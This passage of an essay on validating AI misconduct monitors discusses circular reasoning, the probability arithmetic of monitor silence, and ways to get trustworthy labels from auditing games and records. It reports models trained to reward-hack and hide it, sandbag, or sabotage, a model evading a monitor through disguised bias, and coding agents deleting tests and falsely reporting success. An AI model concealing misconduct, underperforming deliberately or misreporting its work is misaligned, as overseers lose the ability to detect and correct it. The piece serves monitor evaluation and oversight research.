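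Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, makes the same point with colour vision. A man with no idea whether his colour vision works asks a friend to hold up cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked, and he does the same for the rest. He knew beforehand that every card would count as a success, and Cohen concludes that the test cannot confirm anything about the man's vision.

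Cohen concedes that the man has a little evidence in his favour, because the colours could have seemed to flicker or change and didn't. But if red things always looked green to him, the cards would still look stable. Similarly, running a monitor twice on the same transcript can reveal a fault if the verdicts differ, but it won't reveal a type of misconduct that the monitor misses every time.

The reasoning can rest on a single reading. In cases of *easy knowledge*, someone rules out a source's error by trusting the source once. *Davies on Easy Knowledge* (2014) discusses Cohen's example of a father and son in a furniture shop. The son worries that a table that looks red may be white with red lights shining on it. If the father answers that the table is red, and so cannot be white under red lights, he has used the table's appearance to dismiss a doubt about that appearance. The coding agent's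 developer reasons the same way about a single task by arguing that the monitor raised no flag, that the task therefore contained no misconduct, and that the monitor therefore missed none. In *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, Jackson criticises Cohen's presentation and argues that the issue depends on epistemic priority, meaning which of two things a person has to know before the other. In this case, the developer has to know that the monitor is accurate before knowing that the task contained no misconduct.

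### Where the reasoning breaks

Philosophers who reject Roxanne's conclusion disagree about which step to reject, and the choice affects what a developer may keep. Vogel proposed a ban on rule-circularity, under which nobody can justify a belief that a rule is reliable by applying that rule. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a principle called No Feedback. In Cohen's simplified statement, if someone reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion and from there to a final one, and the premises alone do not support the final one, then the last inference fails. "The gauge reads F" is not by itself evidence that the gauge is reliable, so Roxanne cannot use it to support that conclusion by first inferring "the tank is full".

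Both proposals are meant to let Roxanne keep the belief that the tank is full and stop her only when she draws conclusions about the gauge. Cohen argues that this cannot work. If she may believe that the gauge reads "F" and that the tank is full, she may surely believe that the reading matches the tank, since that follows from the other two beliefs. Denying this means denying that justification extends to the obvious consequences of justified beliefs. He concludes that a ban strong enough to stop Roxanne would also stop her from relying on the gauge in the first place without any reason to trust it.

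If Cohen is right, a developer who concedes to a reviewer that nobody has validated the monitor cannot also claim that the 99,000 unflagged tasks were harmless. If a task was not flagged and involved no misconduct, the monitor was right about it. A developer entitled to claim that all 99,000 tasks were harmless would therefore also be entitled to claim an excellent record for the monitor, which the concession rules out.

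Weisberg also argued that the problem remains even after a proper validation. He imagined Starla, who knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads its first sentence, believes it, counts this as a success for the paper, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence is true. Cohen disagrees with Weisberg about what the example proves, but accepts that Starla isn't entitled to even that slight increase in confidence. She already knew that the first sentence was probably true, and when she read it she learned only which sentence it was. So if a monitor flagged 45 of 50 planted cases, its estimated detection rate should stay at roughly 90% however many months pass without a flag.

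*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's blanket rejection of bootstrapping is unwarranted, and that modest restrictions taken from an older discussion in the philosophy of science are enough to rule out the bad cases. A reviewer has reason to hope this is right, because ordinary engineering would be impossible without some arguments in which parts of a system help to test other parts.

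### Perception as a special case

A developer accused of circularity may answer that all justification is circular in the end. Alston gives the best support for this answer. He imagines checking someone's belief that a goldfinch is outside the kitchen window. A second person can look, but that uses perception again. A camera can record the scene, but somebody has to look at the photograph or read the instrument that analyses it. Successful predictions and agreement among observers don't help either, since we have to look to see whether a prediction came true and listen to what the observers say.

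Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that many current theories of knowledge allow people to gain knowledge through epistemically circular arguments.

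Alston himself thinks that such an argument can justify its conclusion. He reasons that if an ordinary perceptual belief is justified when it rests on how things look and there is no strong reason to doubt it, then nobody has to establish that perception is reliable before believing that a tree is there. Beliefs about trees can then serve as premises that support the conclusion that perception is reliable. Roxanne's defenders could argue the same way, which is part of why her case troubles philosophers.

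But Alston notes that an epistemically circular argument cannot rationally bring a person who really doubts the conclusion to accept it, because that person will not accept the premises. Battaly, in *How Damaging Is Epistemic Circularity*, makes a similar distinction in reply to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who regards the circularity of our basic sources as virtuous. In her view, we can still be justified in trusting perception, but the circularity prevents us from satisfactorily showing that perception is reliable.

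A safety case is meant to justify its claims to reviewers who have not already accepted them, and part of a reviewer's job is to doubt the monitor. Even on Alston's generous view, then, a circular validation fails at its purpose. The developer may be justified in trusting the monitor, perhaps from long experience building similar systems, but the validation would still give the reviewer no reason to agree.

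The comparison with perception also fails because a monitor is hardly ever a basic source, meaning one that can be checked only by relying on it. Engineers can compare a repository before and after a task to see whether a test file has disappeared, read network records kept by a different machine, or plant misconduct and see whether the monitor flags it. These checks rely on someone's eyes and memory instead of on the monitor. The reviewer and the developer both already trust their eyes, so the checks end at a source they both accept.

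Alston points out that if two sources each get their support from the other, the reasoning is still circular, only with a larger circle. In the same way, a team that validates its action monitor against the verdicts of its chain-of-thought monitor, and the chain-of-thought monitor against the action monitor, has not yet checked either against anything outside the pair.

### Agreement between separate reports

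A second reply to the charge of circularity is that claims can support one another by fitting together. In the philosopher C. I. Lewis's classic example from 1946, several unreliable witnesses tell the same story without having talked to one another. Their agreement is strong evidence, although no single witness deserves much trust, because liars and confused people would be unlikely to arrive at the same story by chance.

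Agreement between two unreliable sources can be strong evidence. Suppose the agent tampered with exactly one of 50 files, and two engineers independently try to identify it. Each is right 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 49 wrong files at random. The probability that both name the right file is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that both name the same wrong file is 0.7 × 0.7 × 1/49 = 0.01. So if they name the same file, it is the right one with probability 0.09/0.10, or 90%.

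This result holds only if the engineers worked separately and each is somewhat better than chance. If the second copied the first, their agreement would leave the figure at 30%. Whether two checks err independently is often hard to establish. Two people who guess blindly are each right one time in 50, and when they agree, the file they name is still right only one time in 50.

The coding agent's circular case meets neither condition. "The agent is well behaved" and "the monitor is accurate" fit together well, but the team derived each claim from the other, and its only evidence for either is the absence of flags.

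### Testing a theory with its own help

Scientists routinely use one part of a theory to test another. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour tried to say when this is legitimate, and he used "bootstrap" as a term of approval. Roughly, evidence confirms a hypothesis if we can use the theory to deduce an instance of the hypothesis from the evidence, and if some other possible evidence would not have yielded an instance by the same deduction.

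The gas law gives a simple example. For a fixed quantity of gas, pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature, or PV = kT, and nobody knows k beforehand. An experimenter measures a pressure of 100 kilopascals, a volume of 2 litres and a temperature of 300 kelvin. Assuming the law, k is 200/300, or about 0.67. This measurement does not confirm the law, since some value of k would fit any three numbers. The experimenter then compresses the gas to 1 litre at 330 kelvin. With k fixed, the law predicts a pressure of 220 kilopascals, but the gauge could show 180. The second measurement therefore tests the law, even though the experimenter used the law to calculate k.

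Douven and Meijs state the condition formally. For each hypothesis in the theory, the evidence must confirm the hypothesis relative to some part of the theory, and there must be other possible evidence that would have disconfirmed it relative to that same part. The actual evidence must also not disconfirm the hypothesis relative to any other part of the theory. In the gas example, a pressure of 180 would have disconfirmed the law.

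*Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* (1983) conceded that David Christensen's counterexamples had made Glymour's original formal definition untenable, and added a principle to rule them out. A reviewer doesn't need to settle that dispute to use the requirement that a test be able to fail. The requirement identifies bad validations but does not fully explain what makes a validation good.

The condition permits more in testing the monitor than a strict reading of the removal test might suggest. Engineers can assume that the agent's software framework records file deletions correctly, which is a claim about the monitored system, and use those records to test the monitor, because the assumption doesn't guarantee that the monitor flagged the deletions. They can also choose the monitor's threshold on January's tasks, with labels from people who read the transcripts, and test it on February's. The January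 tasks serve the same purpose as the first gas measurement. If the engineers reported January's result as the test, they would be doing the same thing as the experimenter who fits k to a single set of numbers.

### How Regnault compared thermometers

Early makers of thermometers had a problem much like the reviewer's, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer marked at the freezing and boiling points of water gives correct temperatures in between only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, an experimenter would have to plot the mercury's volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

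In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to make progress without first solving this problem. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives correct temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. He built mercury thermometers from different sorts of glass. They agreed at the freezing and boiling points because their scales had been fixed there, but at high temperatures they differed by several degrees. Thermometers filled with air at different densities still agreed closely at high temperatures, so Regnault preferred air.

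Regnault used thermometers to judge thermometers, which was legitimate because a thermometer could fail the test, as mercury thermometers did. Agreement at the two fixed points was not evidence, because the calibration guaranteed it, but agreement far above the boiling point might easily not have occurred. He also did not have to assume anything about how mercury or air expands.

He could not show by this method that air expands evenly, because all air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way. The method ruled out some instruments but did not prove the others accurate. A developer can use it on a monitor by running the same transcripts through it under several wordings of its instructions. If the verdicts on a transcript differ, the developer knows that some are wrong, even without ground truth. If they agree, the monitor has passed a test that it might have failed, but it may still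 miss the same misconduct under every wording.

### What silence does to the probabilities

Probability theory shows why an absence of flags cannot be evidence both that the system is safe and that the monitor works. In a simplified case, the monitor watches a system for a trial period and either raises a flag or stays silent. Before the trial, a reviewer assigns a probability of 0.70 to the system being safe and, independently, a probability of 0.50 to the monitor working. If the system is unsafe and the monitor works, the monitor stays silent with probability 0.1. In every other case it is certain to stay silent, because a broken monitor never raises a flag and a working one never flags a safe system.

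The table multiplies the starting probabilities by the chance of silence. The last column repeats the calculation for a monitor that separate validation has raised to 0.95.

| System | Monitor | Chance of silence | Result, monitor at 0.50 | Result, monitor at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Works | 1 | 0.350 | 0.6650 |
| Safe | Broken | 1 | 0.350 | 0.0350 |
| Unsafe | Works | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0285 |
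| Unsafe | Broken | 1 | 0.150 | 0.0150 |
| Total | | | 0.865 | 0.7435 |

Suppose the monitor stays silent. With the monitor at 0.50, the probability that the system is safe becomes

(0.350 + 0.350) / 0.865 ≈ 0.81,

and the probability that the monitor works becomes

(0.350 + 0.015) / 0.865 ≈ 0.42.

Silence from the monitor raises confidence in the system. It lowers confidence in the monitor, because a broken monitor is always silent, while a working one would be silent only 73% of the time (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1).

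A developer cannot recover the loss by arguing that the system is now probably safe and that the monitor deserves credit because silence was probably the right verdict. Both kinds of monitor are silent on a safe system, so if the reviewer knew that the system was safe, the probability that this monitor works would stay at exactly 0.50. If the reviewer knew that the system was unsafe, silence would reduce the probability to 0.015/0.165, or about 0.09. The 0.42 is an average of 0.50 and 0.09, weighted by how likely the system is to be safe, so more confidence in the system cannot raise it above 0.50.

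In this example, only a flag could have raised confidence in the monitor. Only a working monitor flags anything, and it flags only unsafe systems, so a flag would have proved that the monitor works and that the system is unsafe. Because a flag would have raised confidence in the monitor, the absence of one must lower it at least slightly, which is another way to explain the fall to 0.42. Titelbaum rejects investigations that could raise confidence but not lower it for the same reason.

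If separate validation puts the probability that the monitor works at 0.95, its silence is much stronger evidence that the system is safe. The probability that the system is safe rises to 0.70/0.7435, or about 0.94, which leaves a risk of about 6% that it is unsafe, compared with 19% when the monitor's probability of working was 0.50. The probability that the monitor works falls only slightly, from 0.95 to about 0.93. A seeded test could supply the 0.95. In this simplified example, one flag on planted misconduct would show that the monitor works, and the remaining 0.05 allows for the chance that the planted misconduct was easier to spot than real misconduct.

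A developer who reasons in a circle can get the same 0.94. Because the system seems safe, he decides that the monitor is probably excellent and puts 0.95 into the formula. He then reports a risk of 6% when his evidence supports 19%, even though he has observed nothing new.

Waiting longer doesn't help him much. Suppose the trial lasts for many periods, all of them silent, and a working monitor has a new chance of catching an unsafe system in each. The row for an unsafe system and a working monitor shrinks towards zero, but the row for an unsafe system and a broken monitor stays at 0.150. The probability of safety therefore approaches a ceiling of 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. With the monitor validated at 0.95, the ceiling is about 0.98.

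## Obtaining labels that do not come from the monitor

The last calculation used 0.95 to represent a validation with correct labels. A developer can obtain such labels in five ways, listed here in order of preference, starting with the labels that depend least on anyone's interpretation of the agent's behaviour. A thorough validation will use several, because the most certain labels are usually for the most artificial examples of misconduct.

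### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the label comes from an engineer's record of which transcripts she altered, and nothing the monitor, the agent or a reviewer does later can change it. But a detection rate from such a test, such as the 45 of 50 test deletions in the earlier example, applies only to the kind of misconduct she planted.

Even with correct labels, the detection rate can mislead if the altered transcripts differ from the rest in some way unrelated to misconduct. Research on human lying has run into this problem. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of work on detecting lies in text by computer. Of the 289 reports it covers, 74 used genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A program can score well on these by learning how the two groups write,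 so Loconte and colleagues warn that the reported accuracies may be too high.

A planted deletion can be just as recognisable, for example because its timestamp is out of order or the agent never formats commands that way. The engineer can check for this by using the same script to plant harmless changes, such as the deletion of a temporary file that the task told the agent to remove. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 harmful changes and 40 of 50 harmless ones, it is mostly detecting the editing.

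If an unaltered transcript contains real misconduct and the monitor flags it, the test wrongly records a false alarm. Somebody therefore has to read at least the flagged unaltered transcripts before the team reports a false-alarm rate.

### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also plant a tendency in a model instead of an act in a transcript. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team examines the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The first team's record supplies the label. Marks and colleagues proposed this kind of game to validate audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, an objective known as reward hacking, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found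 the objective.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and each can play only once because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. A single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents' success depended on tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data. Anthropic concedes that it also used this game to develop the agents, so the results may not be representative. The same problem would arise from choosing the coding monitor's threshold on January's tasks and then reporting its result on those tasks.

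Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to one country's interests, and hardcoding the expected answers to programming tests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An investigating agent could chat with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

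The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with only one training method risks giving false confidence. Nobody knows which method, if any, resembles the way a real model would come to misbehave. Narrow training may also leave traces in the model's internals that are easier to find than those of a fault that emerged gradually.

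None of these games shows how often an auditor wrongly flags a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless decoys to test this. The red team, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd traits that might arouse suspicion. One overused double negatives, another switched languages while reasoning, and the third was a small model padded with inert layers so that it looked like a large one.

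The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them, and it classified one correctly. It rated all three harmless models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, it caught that sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but it lost confidence in its one earlier success, so it finished with two out of five correct. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and so few models are not enough to estimate a detection rate. Including harmless models still changed the result, because a team that labeled every model a sandbagger would have scored perfectly if the game had counted only sandbaggers.

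An audit at Anthropic went much better on easier material. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and tested them alongside two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of transcripts into one summary. If a safety case relies on such a summary, validating the scores for individual transcripts doesn't show that the summary is reliable.

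The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test on research records instead of models. The 25 human auditors distinguished sabotaged projects from honest ones little better than chance and fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws.

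These games test auditors, most of whom can question a model and follow up a suspicion, whereas a monitor only reads the work it receives. To validate a monitor this way, a developer could give ordinary coding tasks to a model with a planted behaviour and to a harmless copy, and compare how often the monitor flags each model's work. But the label would apply to the model as a whole, while the monitor judges single tasks. On coding tasks from outside users, two of Anthropic's saboteur models committed flagrant sabotage in fewer than 1% of their responses. The developer would therefore still have to find out which tasks contained sabotage before calculating the monitor's sensitivity.

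### Outcomes checked against records

Some misconduct leaves a trace in the files an agent works on. A script can compare the company's repository before and after each of the coding agent's tasks and list the test files that have disappeared. The label then depends on the state of the files, and nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning. Suppose the script finds 300 tasks with missing tests, engineers decide that nobody had asked for the deletion in 240 of them, and the monitor had flagged 150 of the 240. The monitor's sensitivity to this kind of misconduct in real work is then 150/240, or about 63%.

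Such a check shows that an act took place but not why. A missing test may be a sign of misconduct, or the agent may have removed a duplicate. The team therefore needs a written rule for telling these cases apart, and should settle it before anyone looks at the monitor's flags. The check also finds only what the script was written to find. An agent that leaves the file in place but changes the test so that it always passes would not appear in the count.

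The record must also come from somewhere the agent cannot write to, and preferably from somewhere the monitor doesn't read. Suppose both the monitor and the script search the command log for deletions. If the agent empties a file by overwriting it, both will miss it, and the developer will count their agreement as a correct verdict. Comparing the files themselves would expose the problem.

### Controlled changes to the input

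An experiment can sometimes show what caused an action, which records cannot. The tester runs the same task many times with and without one change to the input, and compares the behaviour. For example, the coding agent might do a task 100 times with a note saying that reviewers will look only at the number of failing tests, and 100 times without it. If it deletes tests in 20 runs with the note and in 2 runs without it, the note accounts for roughly 18 of the 20 deletions. The tester can then check whether the monitor flagged the note's influence, which the agent may never have mentioned in its chain of thought.

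This label applies to the set of runs as a whole. Nobody can tell which 2 of the 20 deletions would have happened anyway, so if a monitor flagged 18 deletions, those 18 might include one or both of those 2.

Taylor and colleagues used passwords to confirm that their sandbaggers were hiding an ability. They trained each model to underperform unless its input contained a password, which was a string of meaningless tokens in one case and a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions in the other. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points and the gain was statistically significant over 100 questions. Neither password could help with the questions, so a model that improved must already have had the ability.

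The significance requirement compares the number of questions the model gets right only with the password to the number it gets right only without it. If these counts are 14 and 2, the score rises by 12 points and chance is a poor explanation. If they are 30 and 20, the score rises by 10 points, but the gain could easily be luck because so many answers changed in both directions.

The method fails when the change does more than the tester intended. In the second phase of the game, the blue team trained models on correct demonstrations of a task and looked for a jump in performance. Later analysis showed that training on a single demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, because they learned from the demonstration, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

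### Confirmed incidents

Incidents provide the only labels for serious misconduct that nobody planted or provoked. After harm or a near miss, investigators establish what happened, ideally from records held by the victim or another outside party. Their findings can show that a type of misconduct really occurs, and engineers can run the current monitor on the transcript to see whether it flags the misconduct.

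Known incidents come last among the sources of labels because there are few of them and somebody had to discover each one. Suppose a developer knows of 20 incidents, of which the monitor found 16 and customers reported 4 that it had missed. 16 out of 20 is a poor estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, because the list omits incidents that neither noticed. Incidents that the monitor discovered cannot count towards its sensitivity, so a fairer estimate uses only those discovered without its help. Even those are more likely to involve misconduct with visible consequences, which may be easier to detect.

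An incident can also provide a label without testing the monitor. The Hugging Face attack provided a label but did not test OpenAI's misalignment monitors, because it began where they were not switched on.

### Why intent is hard to label

All five methods work best when the misconduct is an act. To test whether a monitor detects deception, a developer needs labels that cover what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three obstacles to labelling strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

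One difficulty in labelling deception is that a reflex can look like a strategy. A scale adapted from research on animals helps separate the two. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs in order to change what the opponent believes. Only the poker player is a clear case of strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the dog.

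Smith and colleagues apply the distinction to a model that learned to get past a monitor. The model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while the monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing that way. The summaries look the same in either case, so researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the model adjusts.

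A second difficulty is that researchers often get deceptive answers by putting a model in an invented scene, where a false statement may only be part of the role. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK labels the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since an actor who says something false in a play isn't lying to the audience.

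They showed several Google models the MASK prompts, along with real prompts from software developers, and asked whether each was likely to occur in deployment. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Because a yes-or-no question might itself suggest that something is artificial, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the prompt writer's job. It often guessed AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model had the same suspicion while it was answering as the secret service agent.

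The third obstacle is that a prompt may change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of the claim. After most MASK scenes, by contrast, it dropped its role when told, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" An instruction to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect either. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its answer was false but honest, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be wrong.

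We can usually infer what people and animals believe from their actions because we have a fair idea of what they want, but with a language model, both the goal and the belief are in doubt. Agents are somewhat easier because they act as well as talk. If the coding agent deletes a test and then reports that every test passed, the repository is strong evidence that the report is false, although the agent might have lost track of what it had done.

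A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by forbidding acts instead of motives. Removing a test without being asked is then misconduct whether the agent planned it or did it out of habit. But a monitor's sensitivity to habitual deletions may not carry over to deliberate ones that the agent tries to hide. The safety case should specify which of these the validation covered.

### Five ways around the problem

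Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds. The first is to look for known falsehoods, statements that the model believes are untrue, without judging whether it intends to deceive. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of deception, and a model that deceives by making false statements has to state known falsehoods. But the three obstacles remain in a new form, because a researcher still has to separate a known falsehood from a mistake or a trained reflex, decide whether fiction counts as false, and establish what the model believed at the time.

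Researchers could also take labels from the chain of thought, which Smith and colleagues regard as useful but incomplete.

Another approach is to train a model to have a known belief or a habit of lying. Smith and colleagues initially had high hopes for this but found that it mostly shifted the problem to establishing what the training had produced. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so it may produce only reflexes, as they think it probably does in password-locked models. Training on invented documents only sometimes gives a model the intended belief, so researchers have to check for it with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. Checking is even harder if they have also trained the model to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour beyond what the model says, such as a belief about the user's gender that influences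 its advice.

Given this criticism, the games show whether auditors can find a behaviour that the researchers planted and verified, but not whether the auditors could find a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

The fourth workaround is to study misconduct in realistic agent tasks, where a model's actions provide evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this research but find the labels at least as hard to assign, because a model's behavior in real tasks has more possible innocent explanations. Current models may not engage in strategic deception in such settings. Smith and colleagues still see practical value in a detector that catches behavior such as rewriting tests to make them pass, whatever the motive.

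Finally, a developer could test a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Machine learning has often worked this way, and Smith and colleagues stress that they aren't predicting failure. They object that nobody can yet test whether the detector has generalised, because the test would require the examples that the field lacks. Such a test matters because an alarm may lead a developer to pause a deployment, and few would accept that disruption based on a detector that nobody has tested on strategic deception.

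### Labels read from the chain of thought

If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the transcript is usually easy to label. Transcripts without such a statement are harder. Anyone who takes the labels from the chain of thought will mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state its intent there, so a detector that finds only stated deception will seem to find all of it.

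Suppose the coding agent produces 1,000 transcripts, of which 900 are honest and 100 deceptive. It writes down its intention in 60 of the deceptive transcripts but not in the other 40. The researchers label by reading the chain of thought, so they record 60 deceptive and 940 honest transcripts. Detector A responds to the words of a stated plan. It flags 57 of the 60 and nothing else. Detector B flags the same 57 and 30 of the 40 deceptive transcripts with no stated intention.

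| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity by chain-of-thought labels | 57/60 = 95% | 57/60 = 95% |
| False-alarm rate by those labels | 0/940 = 0% | 30/940 = 3.2% |
| True sensitivity | 57/100 = 57% | 87/100 = 87% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0/900 = 0% | 0/900 = 0% |

A developer who relied on these labels would choose A, although B is far better. The labels would also count every improvement in detecting silent deception as an error. Retraining B to remove its supposed false alarms would then teach it to ignore the cases that a chain-of-thought monitor cannot catch. Validating a probe this way is especially unfortunate, since developers often want a probe specifically to cover what the model does not write down.

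Smith and colleagues concede that labels from the chain of thought are sound for the models available when they wrote. Those models could do much less without written reasoning, and all the most sophisticated deception that researchers had observed involved it. But they add that researchers may have had no way to notice deception that a model didn't write down. Newer models may be able to do more without writing out their reasoning, so each one needs fresh evidence that these labels are sound.

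### The same fault in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers use the term "incorporation bias" for cases where the test under study helps determine the diagnosis it is judged against. Suppose a hospital evaluates a blood test on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The test is positive for 60 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

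The hospital doesn't know who is ill, so a panel of doctors makes the diagnosis from a scan. The scan is clear and correct for 50 of the ill patients and 800 of the healthy ones. For the other 150 it is ambiguous, and the panel relies on the blood test. If the test performs as well on these patients as on the others, the panel correctly diagnoses the 30 of the 50 ill patients who test positive and declares the other 20 healthy. It also declares 10 of the 100 healthy patients ill.

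| | Patients | Positive blood test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Truly healthy | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Ill according to the panel | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Healthy according to the panel | 910 | 80 | 8.8% |

The study reports a sensitivity of 78% for a test that detects 60% of cases. The test missed 40 ill patients, but 20 of them were not counted as ill because the panel used the same negative result to call them healthy. The panel consulted the blood test for only 15% of the patients, those whose diagnosis was in doubt. Engineers who label transcripts can introduce the same error if they decide most cases on their own but look at the monitor's explanation when they are unsure.

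Psychologists use the term criterion contamination for irrelevant influences on the criterion, the standard used to judge a test. For example, an employer may compare applicants' aptitude test scores with supervisors' ratings a year later, using the ratings as the criterion. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may give the high scorers better ratings, which would make even a useless test appear to predict success. Friendship with an employee can also contaminate a rating.

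A reviewer can usually find incorporation bias by reading the labelling rule, because the test is officially part of the diagnosis. Contamination can occur even when the rule doesn't mention the test, so the reviewer has to ask what the people who assigned the labels could see. The people who labelled the coding agent's 1,000 flagged tasks knew that the monitor had flagged every one. Hiding the scores would not have changed this, because they received only flagged tasks. If unflagged tasks had been mixed in, they could not have inferred a flag just from receiving a task.

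### How weak labels change the measured accuracy

Loconte and colleagues provide some evidence of how much label quality matters, though their review covers lies told by people, not AI systems. Across 3,653 classification models, they found an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. They also graded the labels. The best were clear and verifiable, as when a participant describes a video that the researchers can watch. The next best were clear but not verifiable, because researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In the weakest grades, researchers inferred the label from something else, such as a court's verdict or an observer's impression.

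Only 36 of the 289 reports used clear and verifiable labels, while 110 used unverifiable ones. After adjustment for other differences between studies, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones. This is an association across studies, so it does not prove that the labels caused the difference. Loconte and colleagues suggest that instructions to lie or tell the truth may separate the two more cleanly than real statements do. People often put invented details into true accounts and base their lies on true memories, and a label that records only the instruction does not capture this.

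Inferred labels were associated with lower accuracy. The difference was 5.2 points when researchers inferred the labels from a plausible source, such as a verdict, and 69.4 points for the weakest labels. Loconte and colleagues advise caution about the larger figure because nearly all of the weakest labels came from one type of online data, so the analysis could not separate the effect of label quality from the effect of data type.

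Wrong labels can make a detector look either worse or better than it is. If a detector is right 90% of the time and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, it will match the label in only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If the wrong labels tend to fall on cases where the detector also errs, as with the hospital's panel, it can look better than it is. A developer therefore cannot assume that rough labels give a cautious estimate.

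A team that tells a model to misbehave and labels everything that follows as misconduct has a problem similar to that of the unverifiable grade. The model may refuse, fail or do something harmless, so the team has to check that the act took place. The 5.7 points are slightly more than the 4.7 points of accuracy a classifier lost when researchers tested it on a separate dataset instead of by cross-validation within one. Most reviewers would question a monitor tested only on data like its training set, and they have about as much reason to ask whether anyone verified the labels.

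## Measuring what the monitor misses

Good labels are of limited use if the developer labels only the tasks that the monitor flagged. The monitor flagged 1,000 of the coding agent's tasks, and 200 of those flags were confirmed, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 20%. To estimate its sensitivity, someone has to read a sample of the 99,000 unflagged tasks, or plant misconduct and count how much of it the monitor flags.

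### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test go on to a definitive examination, and they call the resulting error verification bias. For example, a biopsy shows whether a man has prostate cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA blood test is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

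Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

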